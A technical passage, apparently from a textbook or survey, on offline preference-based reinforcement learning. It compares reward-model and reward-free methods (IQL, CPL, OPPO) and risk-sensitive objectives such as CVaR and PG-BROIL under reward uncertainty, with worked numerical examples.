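At τ = 0.5, V(s) is the average value of the recorded actions, and as τ approaches 1, it approaches the highest of their values. Suppose that in some state, one in ten recorded actions is worth 10 and the rest are worth 0. V is then 1 at τ = 0.5, 5 at τ = 0.9 and 9.2 at τ = 0.99. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes more generally that offline learning can improve on the data without maximising over unsupported actions.

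IQL uses separate networks for V and Q so that lucky outcomes don't inflate the estimated value of an action. If an action pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, its expected value is 1, but an expectile over its outcomes at τ = 0.9 would be 5. IQL therefore averages over outcomes when it fits Q and applies the expectile only across actions, when it fits V.

This doesn't protect it from errors in the labels. Suppose that in every state the recorded actions are equally good, but their labels have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary average of the labels would give V about the right value. At τ = 0.9, V is about 0.86 too high after one step, and each earlier state adds its own excess, so with γ = 0.99 the total approaches 86. A uniform excess wouldn't change the policy's decisions, but the excess is larger where the labels are noisier, so it pulls the policy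 towards states where the reward model is least reliable. Any algorithm that looks ahead to the best recorded action has this problem. The shorter horizon in Yang and colleagues' OPRIDE limits the accumulation, because an error ten steps ahead counts for 35% of its size at γ = 0.9, compared with 90% at γ = 0.99.

### Error about rewards and error about where actions lead

AWR, CQL and IQL all guard against acting on bad predictions of where unfamiliar actions lead, but even with correct predictions, a policy can learn the wrong behavior if the learned reward is wrong. In an earlier example, all the comparisons came from the left-hand side of the maze, and all seven reward networks learned to reward downward motion everywhere. Even if the recordings cover the right-hand side thoroughly, with thousands of trips in both directions, all three algorithms train the robot to go the wrong way round,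 without any extrapolation. AWR gives large weights to the recorded downward actions, CQL leaves their values high because they are in the data, and IQL treats them as the best recorded choice.

In the opposite case, the reward function is perfect, but the recorded data doesn't include one corner of the maze. The safeguards would help with this problem, but more comparisons wouldn't.

Staying near the data gives some indirect protection against a bad reward, since it limits the policy to things that some earlier controller did. The amount of protection depends on the controller, because a careful driver's recordings contain far fewer harmful actions to copy than a random controller's.

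The two kinds of error can also interact. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a choice between a safe action and a gamble that leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad state otherwise. In the example's four comparisons, the gamble happens to end well in three of the five segments that contain it. When a segment with a lucky gamble is preferred, the usual model credits both the good state and the decision to gamble, so the gamble gets a higher reward than the safe action. An offline algorithm may then choose to gamble even if it learns the 10% odds correctly from the recordings.

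Their remedy is a reward that depends on the state, the action and what happened next. To label a transition, the program samples likely futures from a model trained on all the recordings and averages the reward over them. Most of the futures sampled for the gamble are bad, so its label falls. This uses the large dataset to correct a bias in the small one, though each transition still gets a single number.

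### Tasks that no recording showed

Besides the counter-clockwise orbits, Shin and colleagues used the open-maze recordings to train policies that orbited clockwise, traced a Z or a digital 2, or stayed near the top. In the medium maze, they added a forbidden region in the middle. After 25 questions chosen by ensemble disagreement, the robot took a longer route to the goal, around the forbidden region. The evidence for these behaviours is mostly pictures of sample trajectories, which show that the method can work but don't measure how often the robot enters the forbidden region.

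In the CartPole experiment, a cart moves along a track with a pole hinged to it. The data are 1,000 random trajectories of 200 steps each. Shin and colleagues removed the usual rule that ends an episode when the pole falls, so the pole could swing right round. The table shows the average number of steps, out of 200, on which each behaviour occurred with the cart in view.

| Behaviour | Random recordings | OPRL policy |
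|---|---|---|
| Balancing the pole | 23.07 | 111.35 |
| Spinning it clockwise | 71.39 | 128.20 |
| Spinning it counter-clockwise | 72.12 | 190.37 |

All three behaviours were much more common under the trained policies than in the recorded data, so the policies did more than copy it. The counter-clockwise policy spun the pole correctly 95% of the time, but the balancing policy succeeded on only 56% of steps. The two spinning tasks are mirror images and were about equally common in the recordings, so the gap of 62 steps between them probably comes from differences in the learned rewards or the training runs. Without a policy trained on a hand-written reward for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall in balancing is due to the learned reward rather than the random data.

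### Stitching and its limits

Shin and colleagues attribute these results to stitching, which means joining parts of different recordings into a new behaviour. Suppose ten recorded trips pass through a crossroads, and nine continue to a place worth 0 and one to a place worth 10. At an earlier junction, the robot can either head for the crossroads or take an exit worth 3. Ignoring discounting, the crossroads has an average value of 1, so an algorithm that relies on that average sends the robot to the exit. The robot would have turned the right way at the crossroads, but it never gets there because the average is based on the turns in the recordings. IQL with τ = 0.9 values the crossroads at 5, so the robot goes there and continues to the place worth 10.

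Kostrikov and colleagues call methods of the first kind single-step and include AWR among them. They demonstrated the difference in a small U-shaped maze with one good trajectory and 99 random ones. The single-step method's values fell to almost zero a short distance from the goal, while IQL's stayed close to the true optimal values. They also ran larger tests on D4RL with the true rewards. The table gives total scores over nine locomotion datasets, many of which contain near-optimal behaviour, and over six AntMaze datasets, most of which require stitching.

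| Method | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 466.7 | 100.2 |
| Single-step method | 684.6 | 125.3 |
| CQL | 698.5 | 303.6 |
| IQL | 692.4 | 378.0 |

On the two datasets from the largest maze, the single-step method scored zero, and even IQL scored only 39.6 and 47.5.

Most of OPRL's experiments used AWR, which seems to conflict with these results. The likely explanation is that the orbit task needs very little look-ahead. If the learned reward is high for every step in the right direction, the policy can orbit just by picking the recorded action that goes that way in each state. Comparisons can supply such a reward. If people judge segments by regret, as Knox and colleagues argue, the learned reward already reflects future consequences.

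Where the reward gives less guidance or the data are poor, the choice of algorithm can matter more than the reward. With the true reward on the random HalfCheetah recordings, AWR reached a raw score of 11.0 and CQL reached 3,140.7. OPRL's score of 113.7 on this dataset is normalised so that AWR's 11.0 equals 100, which makes its raw score only about 52. But AWR did better than CQL in both mazes, scoring 104.4 to CQL's 83.4 in one and 134.6 to 107.9 in the other.

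Stitching also requires recordings that share states. The maze robot's state includes its velocity, so two trips that cross the same point in opposite directions don't share a state, and the robot has to brake and turn before it can switch from one to the other. If no recording shows that manoeuvre, the join relies entirely on the network's generalisation. A network may also treat two nearby points as interchangeable when there is a wall between them. Finally, a per-step reward can score a joined behaviour only by adding up the scores of its steps, so no such reward on position and velocity can express a preference for visiting every side of the maze equally often.

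### Training without a reward model

This last limitation is one argument for leaving out the reward model. In *Beyond Reward*, Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023) argue that a single number per step can be an information bottleneck, and that a policy trained separately may exploit loopholes in a badly calibrated reward. Their method, offline preference-guided policy optimisation (OPPO), works as follows.

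1. An encoder compresses each recorded trajectory into a vector z.
2. A policy π(a | s, z) learns to reproduce the trajectory from its vector.
3. The program adjusts a target vector z\* to lie closer to the vectors of preferred trajectories than to those of rejected ones, and adjusts the encoder at the same time.
4. After training, the policy acts with z\* as its input.

With simulated answers on nine locomotion datasets, OPPO scored 717.7 in total. A Decision Transformer, which uses a similar network to predict actions from a desired return, scored 683.0 with a learned reward and 714.5 with the true one. All of OPPO's lead over the Decision Transformer with the learned reward came from the three Hopper datasets, and each result averages only three runs. The Hopper scores were obtained with 50,000 comparisons, and OPPO's total on those datasets fell from 283.1 to 250.9 with 500.

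Contrastive preference learning (CPL), from Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, starts from the regret model of how people choose. In a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards randomness, an action's optimal advantage equals κ log π\*(a | s), where π\* is the best policy and κ is a fixed scale. The policy's own log-probabilities can therefore replace the advantages in the preference model. Leaving out discounting, this gives

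P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ [Σ_A log π(a | s) − Σ_B log π(a | s)]))

Training the policy is then an ordinary classification problem that requires no Q-function or look-ahead. The unknown constant in the learned rewards also disappears, because the policy's probabilities must sum to one.

The answers are still ambiguous. Suppose A and B are single actions in the same state and a third action is unrecorded. With κ = 1, a policy that gives these actions probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 predicts that the person prefers A 80% of the time. So does a policy that gives them 0.2, 0.05 and 0.75, which usually takes the unrecorded action. Hejna and colleagues break such ties by reducing the rejected segment's weight in the formula, which favours policies that give recorded actions more probability. This guards against unfamiliar actions but, like the offline algorithms, doesn't correct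 a misleading comparison.

CPL beat a learned reward with IQL on five of six simulated robot-arm tasks when each segment appeared in one comparison and the policy received the state directly. With camera images, the two performed about equally, but CPL trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5. The comparison answers favour CPL because a program generated them from regret, as CPL assumes, although Hejna and colleagues argue that such answers should help the reward-based method too. The reported scores are also favourable because they are the best average over several checkpoints, and a truly offline learner can't run the policy to find the best checkpoint.

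Results are more mixed when the answers come from humans. The next table gives scores on four datasets with 100 or 500 human comparisons each. Preference Transformer is a reward model that takes earlier steps into account.

| Dataset | Learned reward, IQL | Preference Transformer, IQL | CPL | OPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 | 107.8 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 | 93.1 |
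| Walker, medium-expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 | 106.4 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 | 74.9 |
| Total | 320.3 | 352.4 | 339.0 | 382.2 |

The OPPO scores come from Kang and colleagues, whose own runs of Preference Transformer totalled 334.9, so the last column isn't strictly comparable with the others. Because CPL had so few answers to learn from, Hejna and colleagues first trained a model to predict the person's choices and used it to label many more pairs. OPPO has the best results here, but it also uses a different policy network, so its lead can't be attributed solely to the absence of a reward model.

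*Binary Reward Labeling* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a much simpler method that labels rewards without a learned model. It gives every step in a preferred segment a reward of +1 and every step in a rejected segment −1, then runs a standard offline algorithm. If no state-action pair appears twice and rewards must lie between −1 and 1, no other labels fit the answers better. On nine locomotion datasets with simulated answers, the method scored 586.86, against 506.04 for a learned reward model and 764.67 for the true rewards. It is a useful baseline for checking whether a learned reward model improves results. But it can't label recordings outside the comparisons, so with 15 comparisons of 50-step segments, it would label at most 1,500 of the small maze's million transitions.

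In more recent work, *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025) combine recordings with further practice. Their method first imitates expert demonstrations and then collects comparisons of new attempts, using only policies close to the imitation. They prove that the radius of this permitted set shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations halve the radius. In their simulated tests, the method lost less return while learning than either imitation or online preference learning alone. The agent has to act during the second stage, so the method isn't offline, and it relies on expert demonstrations, which OPRL doesn't need. The tests of OPRL, OPPO, CPL and binary labelling also took place in simulation, so they don't show how well these policies would handle the wear,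 delays and sensor noise of a physical robot.

Leaving out the reward model makes it harder for a learner to act on its uncertainty. With a set of plausible reward functions, a program can compute a proposed behaviour's return under each one, including the few that give the lowest returns. It can also relabel new recordings without asking the person anything. OPPO produces one target vector and CPL one policy, and neither offers a direct way to do these things. A program could train several CPL policies and measure their disagreement, but that disagreement would mix uncertainty about what the person wants with uncertainty about actions missing from the recordings.

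## Choosing an objective that accounts for reward uncertainty

Under a reward posterior, a policy has one expected return for each plausible reward function. To compare policies, a learner has to reduce each policy's returns to a single number. The rule it uses determines whether the spread of the posterior affects behaviour.

### Averaging ignores the spread

Let v(π, r) be the expected return of policy π under reward function r. Let u_π(s, a) be the policy's occupancy, meaning the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. The return is the sum of the rewards weighted by occupancy. If r̄ is the mean reward function, then

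E[v(π, r)] = E[Σ u_π(s, a) r(s, a)]

= Σ u_π(s, a) E[r(s, a)] = v(π, r̄)

The second line follows because occupancy depends on the policy and the environment but not on the reward function. Maximising the expected return over the posterior is therefore the same as maximising the return under the mean reward. Two posteriors with the same mean lead to the same policy, even if one is much wider. The proof assumes that the agent learns nothing more about the reward while it acts.

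If the posterior is correct and the person cares only about average return, the learner should maximise expected return under the posterior. One reason for more caution is that errors about the reward don't average out. A robot that takes a thousand independent gambles ends up close to its expected total, but a robot with the wrong reward function is wrong on all thousand runs, and so is every copy of it. A person may reasonably give up some expected return to avoid that. Another reason is that the posterior is only approximate, and policy training tends to find behaviour whose reward the posterior mean overestimates. Caution helps with this only if the posterior is wide where its mean is wrong.

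### Rules that use the spread

Let X be a policy's return under a reward function drawn from the posterior. The main alternatives to maximizing the mean of X are as follows.

- **Worst case:** the lowest value of X among the plausible reward functions.
- **Variance penalty:** E[X] − c Var[X], where c sets the size of the penalty.
- **CVaR:** the average of X over the worst 1 − α share of the posterior. At α = 0.95, this is the average over the worst 5%.
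- **Soft-robust mixture:** λ E[X] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α[X]. The learner uses only the mean at λ = 1 and only CVaR at λ = 0.
- **Entropic value:** −η log E[exp(−X/η)]. A smaller η gives more weight to low returns.

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (BROIL; Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) argues for a mixture of planning for the mean and planning for the worst case. A self-driving car should treat an unknown object in the road as a hazard, and planning for the mean would make it too bold. Worst-case planning would make a robot vacuum cleaner avoid red flooring because it could be lava, even though the robot has little to lose by crossing an unfamiliar floor pattern. A car that considers only improbable disasters might also never merge onto a busy motorway.

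They chose CVaR over a related measure, value at risk (VaR), which is the return at the edge of the worst 1 − α share. VaR ignores how bad the returns beyond that edge are, and finding the policy with the best VaR is NP-hard, so no efficient general algorithm is known. CVaR is easier to optimise because it equals

CVaR_α[X] = max over σ of {σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α)}

The best σ is roughly the VaR. This form also works when the posterior is a finite list of samples.

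The variance penalty is flawed because, unlike the other rules, it penalizes rewards above the mean as much as rewards below it. Suppose one route gives a reward of 0 for certain and another gives 0 or 100 with equal probability. The second route is never worse, but with c = 0.03 it scores 50 − 0.03 × 2,500 = −25, so the learner chooses the first, which scores 0.

The rules also respond differently to the scale of the rewards, which comparisons determine poorly. Doubling every reward doubles both the mean and CVaR, so a soft-robust learner makes the same choices. But it quadruples the variance, and an entropic learner behaves as if η were halved. Settings of α and λ therefore transfer between tasks more easily than settings of c or η.

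### Crossing an uncertain region

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, extended BROIL to continuous control with a method called PG-BROIL. In one of their tests, a robot can cut through a grey region on the way to its goal or take a longer route around it. The region might be grass, which is usually easy to cross but may hide mud or holes. The value of crossing, b, is uncertain:

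| b | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The paper's formula subtracts b from the reward, but its text describes crossing as favourable on average because b has a mean of +5. The calculations below therefore treat b as a bonus and assume that the robot receives it once.

The mean is −25 − 2 + 0 + 12 + 20 = 5. At α = 0.95, the worst 5% of cases are all −500, so CVaR is −500. At α = 0.9, the worst 10% are half −500 and half −40, so CVaR is −270.

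Suppose the longer route costs 100 more than crossing would without any bonus. A robot that maximises the mean crosses the region, because 5 is more than −100. A worst-case robot goes round. At α = 0.95, a soft-robust robot crosses if

5λ − 500(1 − λ) > −100

which holds when λ is above about 0.79. At α = 0.9, the threshold is about 0.62. The same λ can therefore lead to different behaviour depending on α. At λ = 0.7, the robot crosses if α = 0.9 and goes round if α = 0.95.

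A person can use this to choose λ before deployment. Someone who would accept a loss of exactly 100 to avoid this gamble has, in effect, chosen λ = 0.79 at α = 0.95. Another option is to maximise the mean while keeping CVaR at or above a set limit, an approach that *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (2022) describes for uncertain environments. A person who requires a CVaR of at least −150 rules out crossing at either level of α and does not have to pick a λ.

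These calculations all depend on the posterior samples including the −500 case. A sample of 20 reward functions misses it 36% of the time, and a sample of seven misses it 70% of the time. When it is missing, even a robot that plans for the worst case crosses, because the largest possible loss in its sample is 40.

### One formula for several rules

The entropic value links the mean, the worst case and the variance penalty. Hahami and colleagues derive it by imagining an adversary who replaces the posterior P with another distribution Q to lower the expected reward. The adversary has to pay for the change, and the price is η times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

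KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(r) log [Q(r) / P(r)]

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when they are identical and grows as Q moves probability to outcomes that P considers unlikely. It is infinite if Q gives any probability to an outcome that P rules out. The adversary chooses Q to minimise

E_Q[X] + η KL(Q‖P)

The solution Q multiplies each outcome's probability under P by exp(−X/η) and rescales the results to sum to one. Substituting this Q into the expression gives the entropic value, −η log E_P[exp(−X/η)].

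When η is very large, the penalty for moving Q away from P is so high that Q stays close to P, and the entropic value approaches the mean. As η approaches zero, the penalty vanishes and the entropic value approaches the worst case, which is the lowest return m. To see this, let p be the probability of m. Then E[exp(−X/η)] lies between p exp(−m/η) and exp(−m/η), so the entropic value lies between m and m + η log(1/p), and the upper bound falls to m as η approaches zero.

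If X is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², then E[exp(−X/η)] = exp(−μ/η + σ²/(2η²)). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −η gives

μ − σ²/(2η)

This is the variance penalty with c = 1/(2η). For non-Gaussian distributions, it is only the start of a series whose next terms depend on skewness and tail weight. The grey region has a variance of 14,035 and a long tail of bad outcomes, so the Gaussian formula works poorly there.

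| η | Entropic value of crossing | Gaussian formula | Adversary's probability of −500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −3 | −2 | 8% |
| 165 | −100 | −38 | 57% |
| 100 | −210 | −65 | 91% |
| 10 | −470 | −697 | Over 99% |

At η = 165, the adversary lowers the expected bonus to −271, and the penalty for the change adds 171, for a total of −100. An entropic robot therefore crosses only if η is above about 165. With the Gaussian formula, it would cross at any η above 67, because the variance doesn't show that nearly all of the risk is on one side. At η = 10, the formula is instead too pessimistic and gives a value below −500, the worst possible outcome. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the ensemble's own predictions could justify such a low value.

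They still recommend the Gaussian formula as the default for small ensembles, because so few members can't give a reliable estimate of skewness. A direct estimate of the entropic value from a few samples is also too high on average, and a single very low sample can dominate it when η is small.

Hahami and colleagues also derive a version with the signs reversed, η log E[exp(X/η)], by treating the reward as another unknown in a Bayesian calculation. This version raises the value of behaviour whose reward is uncertain. The cautious version comes from assuming an adversary, so Bayes' theorem alone doesn't justify pessimism.

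### Caution at each step or over a whole policy

A learner can apply any of these rules to the return of a whole policy or to the reward at each step, and the results can be very different. Suppose a policy visits two states, A and B. One reward function gives them rewards of 1 and 0, and the other gives them 0 and 1. The lowest reward in each state is 0, so a learner that takes the minimum at each step values the policy at 0. But the policy's return is 1 under both reward functions, so a learner that takes the minimum over returns values it at 1.

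Taking the minimum at each step never overestimates the worst-case return, but it can be far too pessimistic. A variance penalty at each step can be too large or too small. In this example, the two steps have a total variance of 0.5, while the return has a variance of 0. In the earlier example of 50 steps whose errors all move together, the step variances add up to far less than the variance of the return.

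Applying caution to whole policies also lets the learner hedge. Suppose the agent can visit either A or B but not both, and one reward function gives 1 for A and 0 for B while the other gives the reverse. Always visiting A has a worst case of 0, and so does always visiting B. Choosing between them with a coin toss gives an expected return of 0.5 under both reward functions. A learner that maximises the mean return across reward functions never needs to hedge this way, because some deterministic policy is always among the best.

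If the learner is cautious at each step, it can store one reward, lowered to account for uncertainty, with each recorded transition and then run any offline algorithm. Being cautious over whole policies is less practical because it requires estimating the policy's return under every reward function, and those estimates change whenever the policy does.

It also requires the reward functions to share a common offset, as in the earlier ensemble example. One solution is to measure each policy against a baseline, as v(π, r) − v(baseline, r). If all episodes have the same length, a constant added to every reward cancels out. Brown, Niekum and Petrik call this measure baseline regret and use an expert's demonstrations as the baseline. Uncertainty about any feature that the policy and the expert encounter equally often also cancels out, so the learner is cautious only about departing from the expert's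 behavior.

The choice of baseline determines what counts as safe. If the expert goes round the grey region, crossing is still the risky option and the thresholds for λ don't change. If the expert crosses it, crossing scores 0 under every reward function, while going round scores −100 − b, which has a mean of −105 and a CVaR of −150 at α = 0.95. The soft-robust robot then crosses at every value of λ. In offline learning, the natural baseline is the policy that produced the recordings, so this measure gives poor protection if that policy was unsafe.

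### From BROIL to PG-BROIL

BROIL optimises occupancies instead of a policy. Linear constraints keep the occupancies consistent with the environment's transitions. The return under each sampled reward function is also linear in the occupancies, so CVaR can be optimised with a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. BROIL then converts the best occupancies into a policy. The method requires finite sets of states and actions and known transition probabilities.

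PG-BROIL removes those restrictions by improving a neural network policy step by step. For K sampled reward functions r_k with probabilities p_k, let v_k be the current policy's return under r_k. Each update works as follows.

1. Run the policy in the environment and add up the rewards of every trajectory under all K reward functions. This gives an estimate of each v_k from the same set of trajectories.
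2. Find σ\*, the best σ in the CVaR formula. The expression is made of straight lines that meet at the values v_k, so the program only has to try those K values.
3. Hold σ\* fixed and differentiate the CVaR formula. Reward functions with v_k above σ\* contribute nothing, and each of the others contributes p_k ∇v_k / (1 − α), where ∇v_k is the direction in which changing the policy raises v_k fastest.
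4. Add the gradient of the mean, with weights λ and 1 − λ:

   Σ_k p_k [λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) × 1(v_k ≤ σ\*)] ∇v_k

The term 1(v_k ≤ σ\*) is 1 if v_k ≤ σ\* and 0 otherwise.
5. Estimate each ∇v_k with the usual policy gradient, the average over trajectories of Σ_t ∇log π(a_t | s_t) A_k(s_t, a_t), where A_k is the action's advantage under r_k.

The update therefore has the same form as in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the advantage is a weighted combination of K advantages. With λ = 1, the weights are the posterior probabilities and the method maximises the mean reward. With 20 equally probable functions, α = 0.95 and λ = 0.5, the reward function under which the policy does worst gets a weight of 52.5%, and each of the other 19 gets 2.5%.

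This explains why training can become unstable when λ is close to zero. If an update changes which reward function is worst, more than half the weight moves to the new one at once, and at λ = 0 all of it does. In the grey region test, the policy trained with λ = 0 had a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the one trained with λ = 0.2. Javed and colleagues suspected that the abrupt change in weights was the cause, so they tried the entropic value, whose weights change smoothly. The results were similar, although at low λ the robot cut across the edge of the grey region, which it had avoided entirely with CVaR.

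### What PG-BROIL achieved

In the TrashBot experiment, a robot has to collect pieces of trash in a white area and stay out of the grey area around it. The reward had three features: being in the white area, being in the grey area and picking up trash. Bayesian REX, the sampling method described earlier, produced the posterior from only three human comparisons. The table shows averages over ten training runs, each with 100 test episodes of 100 steps.

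| Method | Trash collected | Steps in grey area |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the preferred demonstrations | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Single best-fitting reward | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 |

The preferred demonstrations spent more time in the white area, so time there correlated with the person's choices without causing them. The mean reward function gave about equal weight to picking up trash and to being in the white area, so a robot could score fairly well under it by staying there. But many of the sampled reward functions gave the white area a negative weight. A robot could score well under those only by picking up trash, and PG-BROIL's policy had to do well under them too.

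The mean-reward agent and PG-BROIL used the same kind of posterior, so the comparison is good evidence that the choice of objective can matter, but it has several weaknesses. Javed and colleagues report PG-BROIL's result for the best λ, 0.8, and the mean-reward agent had no similar setting to tune. An appendix gives a second PG-BROIL result, with 9.2 pieces of trash but 2.0 steps in the grey area, so the improvement in collecting trash is more reliable than the improvement in avoiding the grey area. If picking up trash adds to the reward for being in the white area, the best policy for the mean reward also collects as much trash as it can. Part of the gap may then come from PG-BROIL giving the training algorithm a stronger signal, not from better handling of risk.

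With 20 posterior samples and α = 0.95, CVaR is the return under the worst sample. The TrashBot results therefore come from combining the mean return with the worst of 20 returns, and don't test a detailed estimate of the tail.

The Reacher experiment is a clearer test of caution. A two-jointed arm has to reach a target and may pass through a region of unknown value on the way. None of the demonstrations entered that region, so the five comparisons contained no information about it, and the sampled weights for it ranged from −1 to +1. Their mean was positive, possibly because of chance in the sampling. On average, the mean-reward agent spent 13.5 steps per episode in the region, while PG-BROIL spent 1.7. PG-BROIL also spent slightly longer at the target (102.0 steps against 94.5), but the difference was small relative to the variation between episodes.

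Conditions here favor caution because the posterior is wide exactly where comparisons are missing, and the agent can avoid that region with little loss of reward. However, the experiment counts steps in the uncertain region as failures, so a cautious agent was bound to look better. If the region had contained a bonus, the mean-reward agent would have earned more.

The value of λ also varied a lot between tasks, from 0.15 for Reacher to 0.3 for the Atari game Boxing and 0.8 for TrashBot. On Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 and no other method scored above 1.7. Javed and colleagues describe the TrashBot and Boxing values of λ as the best they found. An offline learner can't choose λ this way, because it has no true scores to compare.

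### What an offline version would have to estimate

PG-BROIL runs its latest policy in the environment before every update. Training took 200,000 environment steps on TrashBot, and the settings for Reacher imply about 3.2 million. An offline version would have to estimate the returns v_k from data collected by other policies.

The learner could train a separate value function for every reward function and update them all whenever the policy changes. This is practical for seven reward functions but not for thousands. If the rewards are linear in a set of features, the learner can do less computation by estimating only the policy's expected total of each feature (64 totals for Bayesian REX) and using these to calculate the return under every sampled reward function. The learner could also run the policy in a model of the environment trained on the recordings.

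All three options introduce errors that PG-BROIL doesn't have. If the recordings lead the learner to misjudge which states a policy visits, the estimated returns may all be wrong, and the spread between them won't show it. When the errors differ between reward functions, CVaR tends to pick out estimates that are too low, because it uses only the lowest ones. Suppose a policy has the same true return under 20 reward functions, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The lowest estimate will be about 19 too low on average.

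There appears to be no published method that trains a policy from recordings alone to maximise CVaR over a reward posterior, but several come close. Pace and colleagues start from the right kind of objective for their Sim-OPRL method, the highest worst-case return over all plausible reward functions and transition models. To make it practical, they replace it with penalties at each step:

r̄(s, a) − c_R u_R(s, a) − c_T u_T(s, a)

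Here u_R is the largest gap between any two reward models, u_T measures the largest disagreement between transition models, and c_R and c_T set how strongly each is penalized. In each state of the two-state example, the mean reward is 0.5 and u_R is 1. With c_R = 1, the policy would score −1, although it earns 1 under both reward functions. The experiments test the transition penalty but don't isolate the benefit of the reward penalty.

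A game between a policy and a reward function avoids caution at each step. In the version from Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (APPO), the policy tries to maximise its advantage over μ, the policy that produced the recordings, while an adversary picks the reward function to minimise

v(π, r) − v(μ, r) + D(r, r̂)

Here r̂ is the reward function fitted to the comparisons, and D is the average amount by which replacing r̂ with r changes the gap in return between two recorded trajectories. As in the KL game, the adversary is penalized for moving away from the learner's estimate, but the penalty depends on changes in returns instead of changes in probabilities. Both μ and D use only differences in return, so an unknown constant added to the reward cancels if episodes are equally long.

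APPO doesn't need new rollouts. Its adversary adjusts a value function so that the policy's actions score lower than the recorded ones, and is penalized when the rewards implied by that function and a learned transition model differ from r̂. The policy then shifts towards actions with higher values, and the two steps repeat. The final policy is the average of the policies from every round, which matters because the best cautious policy may be a mixture. Earlier methods with similar guarantees had to search over every reward function and transition model consistent with the data, which is impractical with neural networks. Kang and Oh report results comparable to the best existing methods on continuous control tasks.

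However, APPO has no posterior. It penalizes the adversary's choice of reward function by its distance from a single fitted one, regardless of how well that choice explains the comparisons. A reward function that fits every answer gets the same penalty as an equally distant one that contradicts half of them. APPO is therefore cautious about the reward, but not specifically where the person's answers leave it uncertain.

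Offline methods that use CVaR-like measures have mostly applied them to the environment. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022) trains an ensemble of environment models on recorded data and avoids actions whose effects are uncertain or risky. It assumes the data include the true rewards.

These pieces could be combined into an offline version of PG-BROIL. The learner would relabel the recordings with a weighted average of the sampled reward functions, train a policy with an algorithm such as IQL, and estimate the policy's return under each reward function. It would then increase the weights of the reward functions with low returns and repeat. Without averaging over rounds, it could switch endlessly between policies, as it would for an agent that can visit only A or B. Nobody appears to have tested this combination on human comparisons.

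### OPRIDE's shorter horizon

OPRIDE, the method of Yang and colleagues, works fully offline and shortens the agent's horizon where its estimates of future return disagree. In each batch of training data, it measures the variance of the estimates from its Q-functions, one for each reward function, and changes the discount factor:

- for the m% of transitions with the highest variance, use γ_small;
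- for the rest, use the normal γ.

In several of the experiments, the best settings were m = 30 and γ_small = 0.7. A next state with an estimated value of 10 adds 9.9 to the target when the discount factor γ is 0.99 but only 7 when it is 0.7, so rewards that depend on an uncertain future count for less.

Using a smaller discount for uncertain transitions discourages them only if values are positive. Yang and colleagues ensure this by defining rewards to lie between 0 and 1. If the robot instead received −1 at every step until it reached its goal, a next state with a value of −10 would add −9.9 at the normal discount but only −7 at the smaller one, so the rule would make uncertain transitions more attractive. Comparisons between segments of equal length can't determine what constant to add to every reward, so the learner has to shift the rewards to make values positive before using the rule.

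The threshold is also relative, so the rule shortens the horizon for 30% of the data and leaves the other 70% unchanged, whether the Q-functions almost agree everywhere or disagree everywhere. Yang and colleagues also tried a version that lowers γ smoothly as the variance grows, and it performed about equally well.

On seven simulated robot-arm tasks with randomly chosen questions, the discount rule averaged 58.1, compared with 45.8 for a reward model without the rule and 46.6 for a method that penalises uncertain rewards. This is useful evidence that acting on disagreement during policy training can help, apart from any benefit of choosing better questions. Yang and colleagues report a much larger advantage over reward penalties in another comparison, but there the discount rule had the benefit of OPRIDE's own questions. The penalties' scores in that comparison are identical to those for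 randomly chosen questions.

The rule is also sensitive to its settings on some tasks. In bin picking, the score was 93.3 at γ_small = 0.7, 74.8 at 0.9 and 72.1 at 0.5. With γ_small fixed, the score fell to 71.4 at m = 10 and 73.2 at m = 50. Choosing these settings without access to true scores is as hard as choosing λ.

### The case against explicit conservatism

Ni and colleagues argue that offline learners often do better without any penalty for uncertainty. Their method, NEUBAY, keeps an ensemble of 100 models of the environment and trains a policy to maximise its average return over them. The policy has a memory, so after deployment it can work out which model is right and adapt.

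Their main example is the earlier choice between two options, where only the first appears in the recordings. The agent chooses 100 times, and half the time the first option gives a reward of 1. A learner with a large enough penalty for uncertainty picks the first option every time. A learner without the penalty tries the second option for a while, then settles on whichever has given more reward.

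Suppose the second option gives a reward either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal probability. Over 100 tries, always picking the first option earns 50 on average. An agent that tries the second option ten times and then chooses correctly earns 47 on average if the rate is 20% and 80 if it is 80%, or 63.5 overall (ignoring the occasional wrong conclusion). The second option is worth trying because the agent can return to the first if the second's rate turns out to be low.

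That argument depends on the agent seeing its rewards. In NEUBAY, the history the policy receives at each step includes every past state, action and reward. An agent trained on human comparisons usually gets no reward signal after deployment. In the example, it could pick the second option a hundred times and never find out whether the person liked the result. Its posterior would stay the same, and the second option would be worth 0.5 on average every time, the same as the first. Trying it would therefore bring no benefit, and a small penalty for uncertainty would not lower the average reward.

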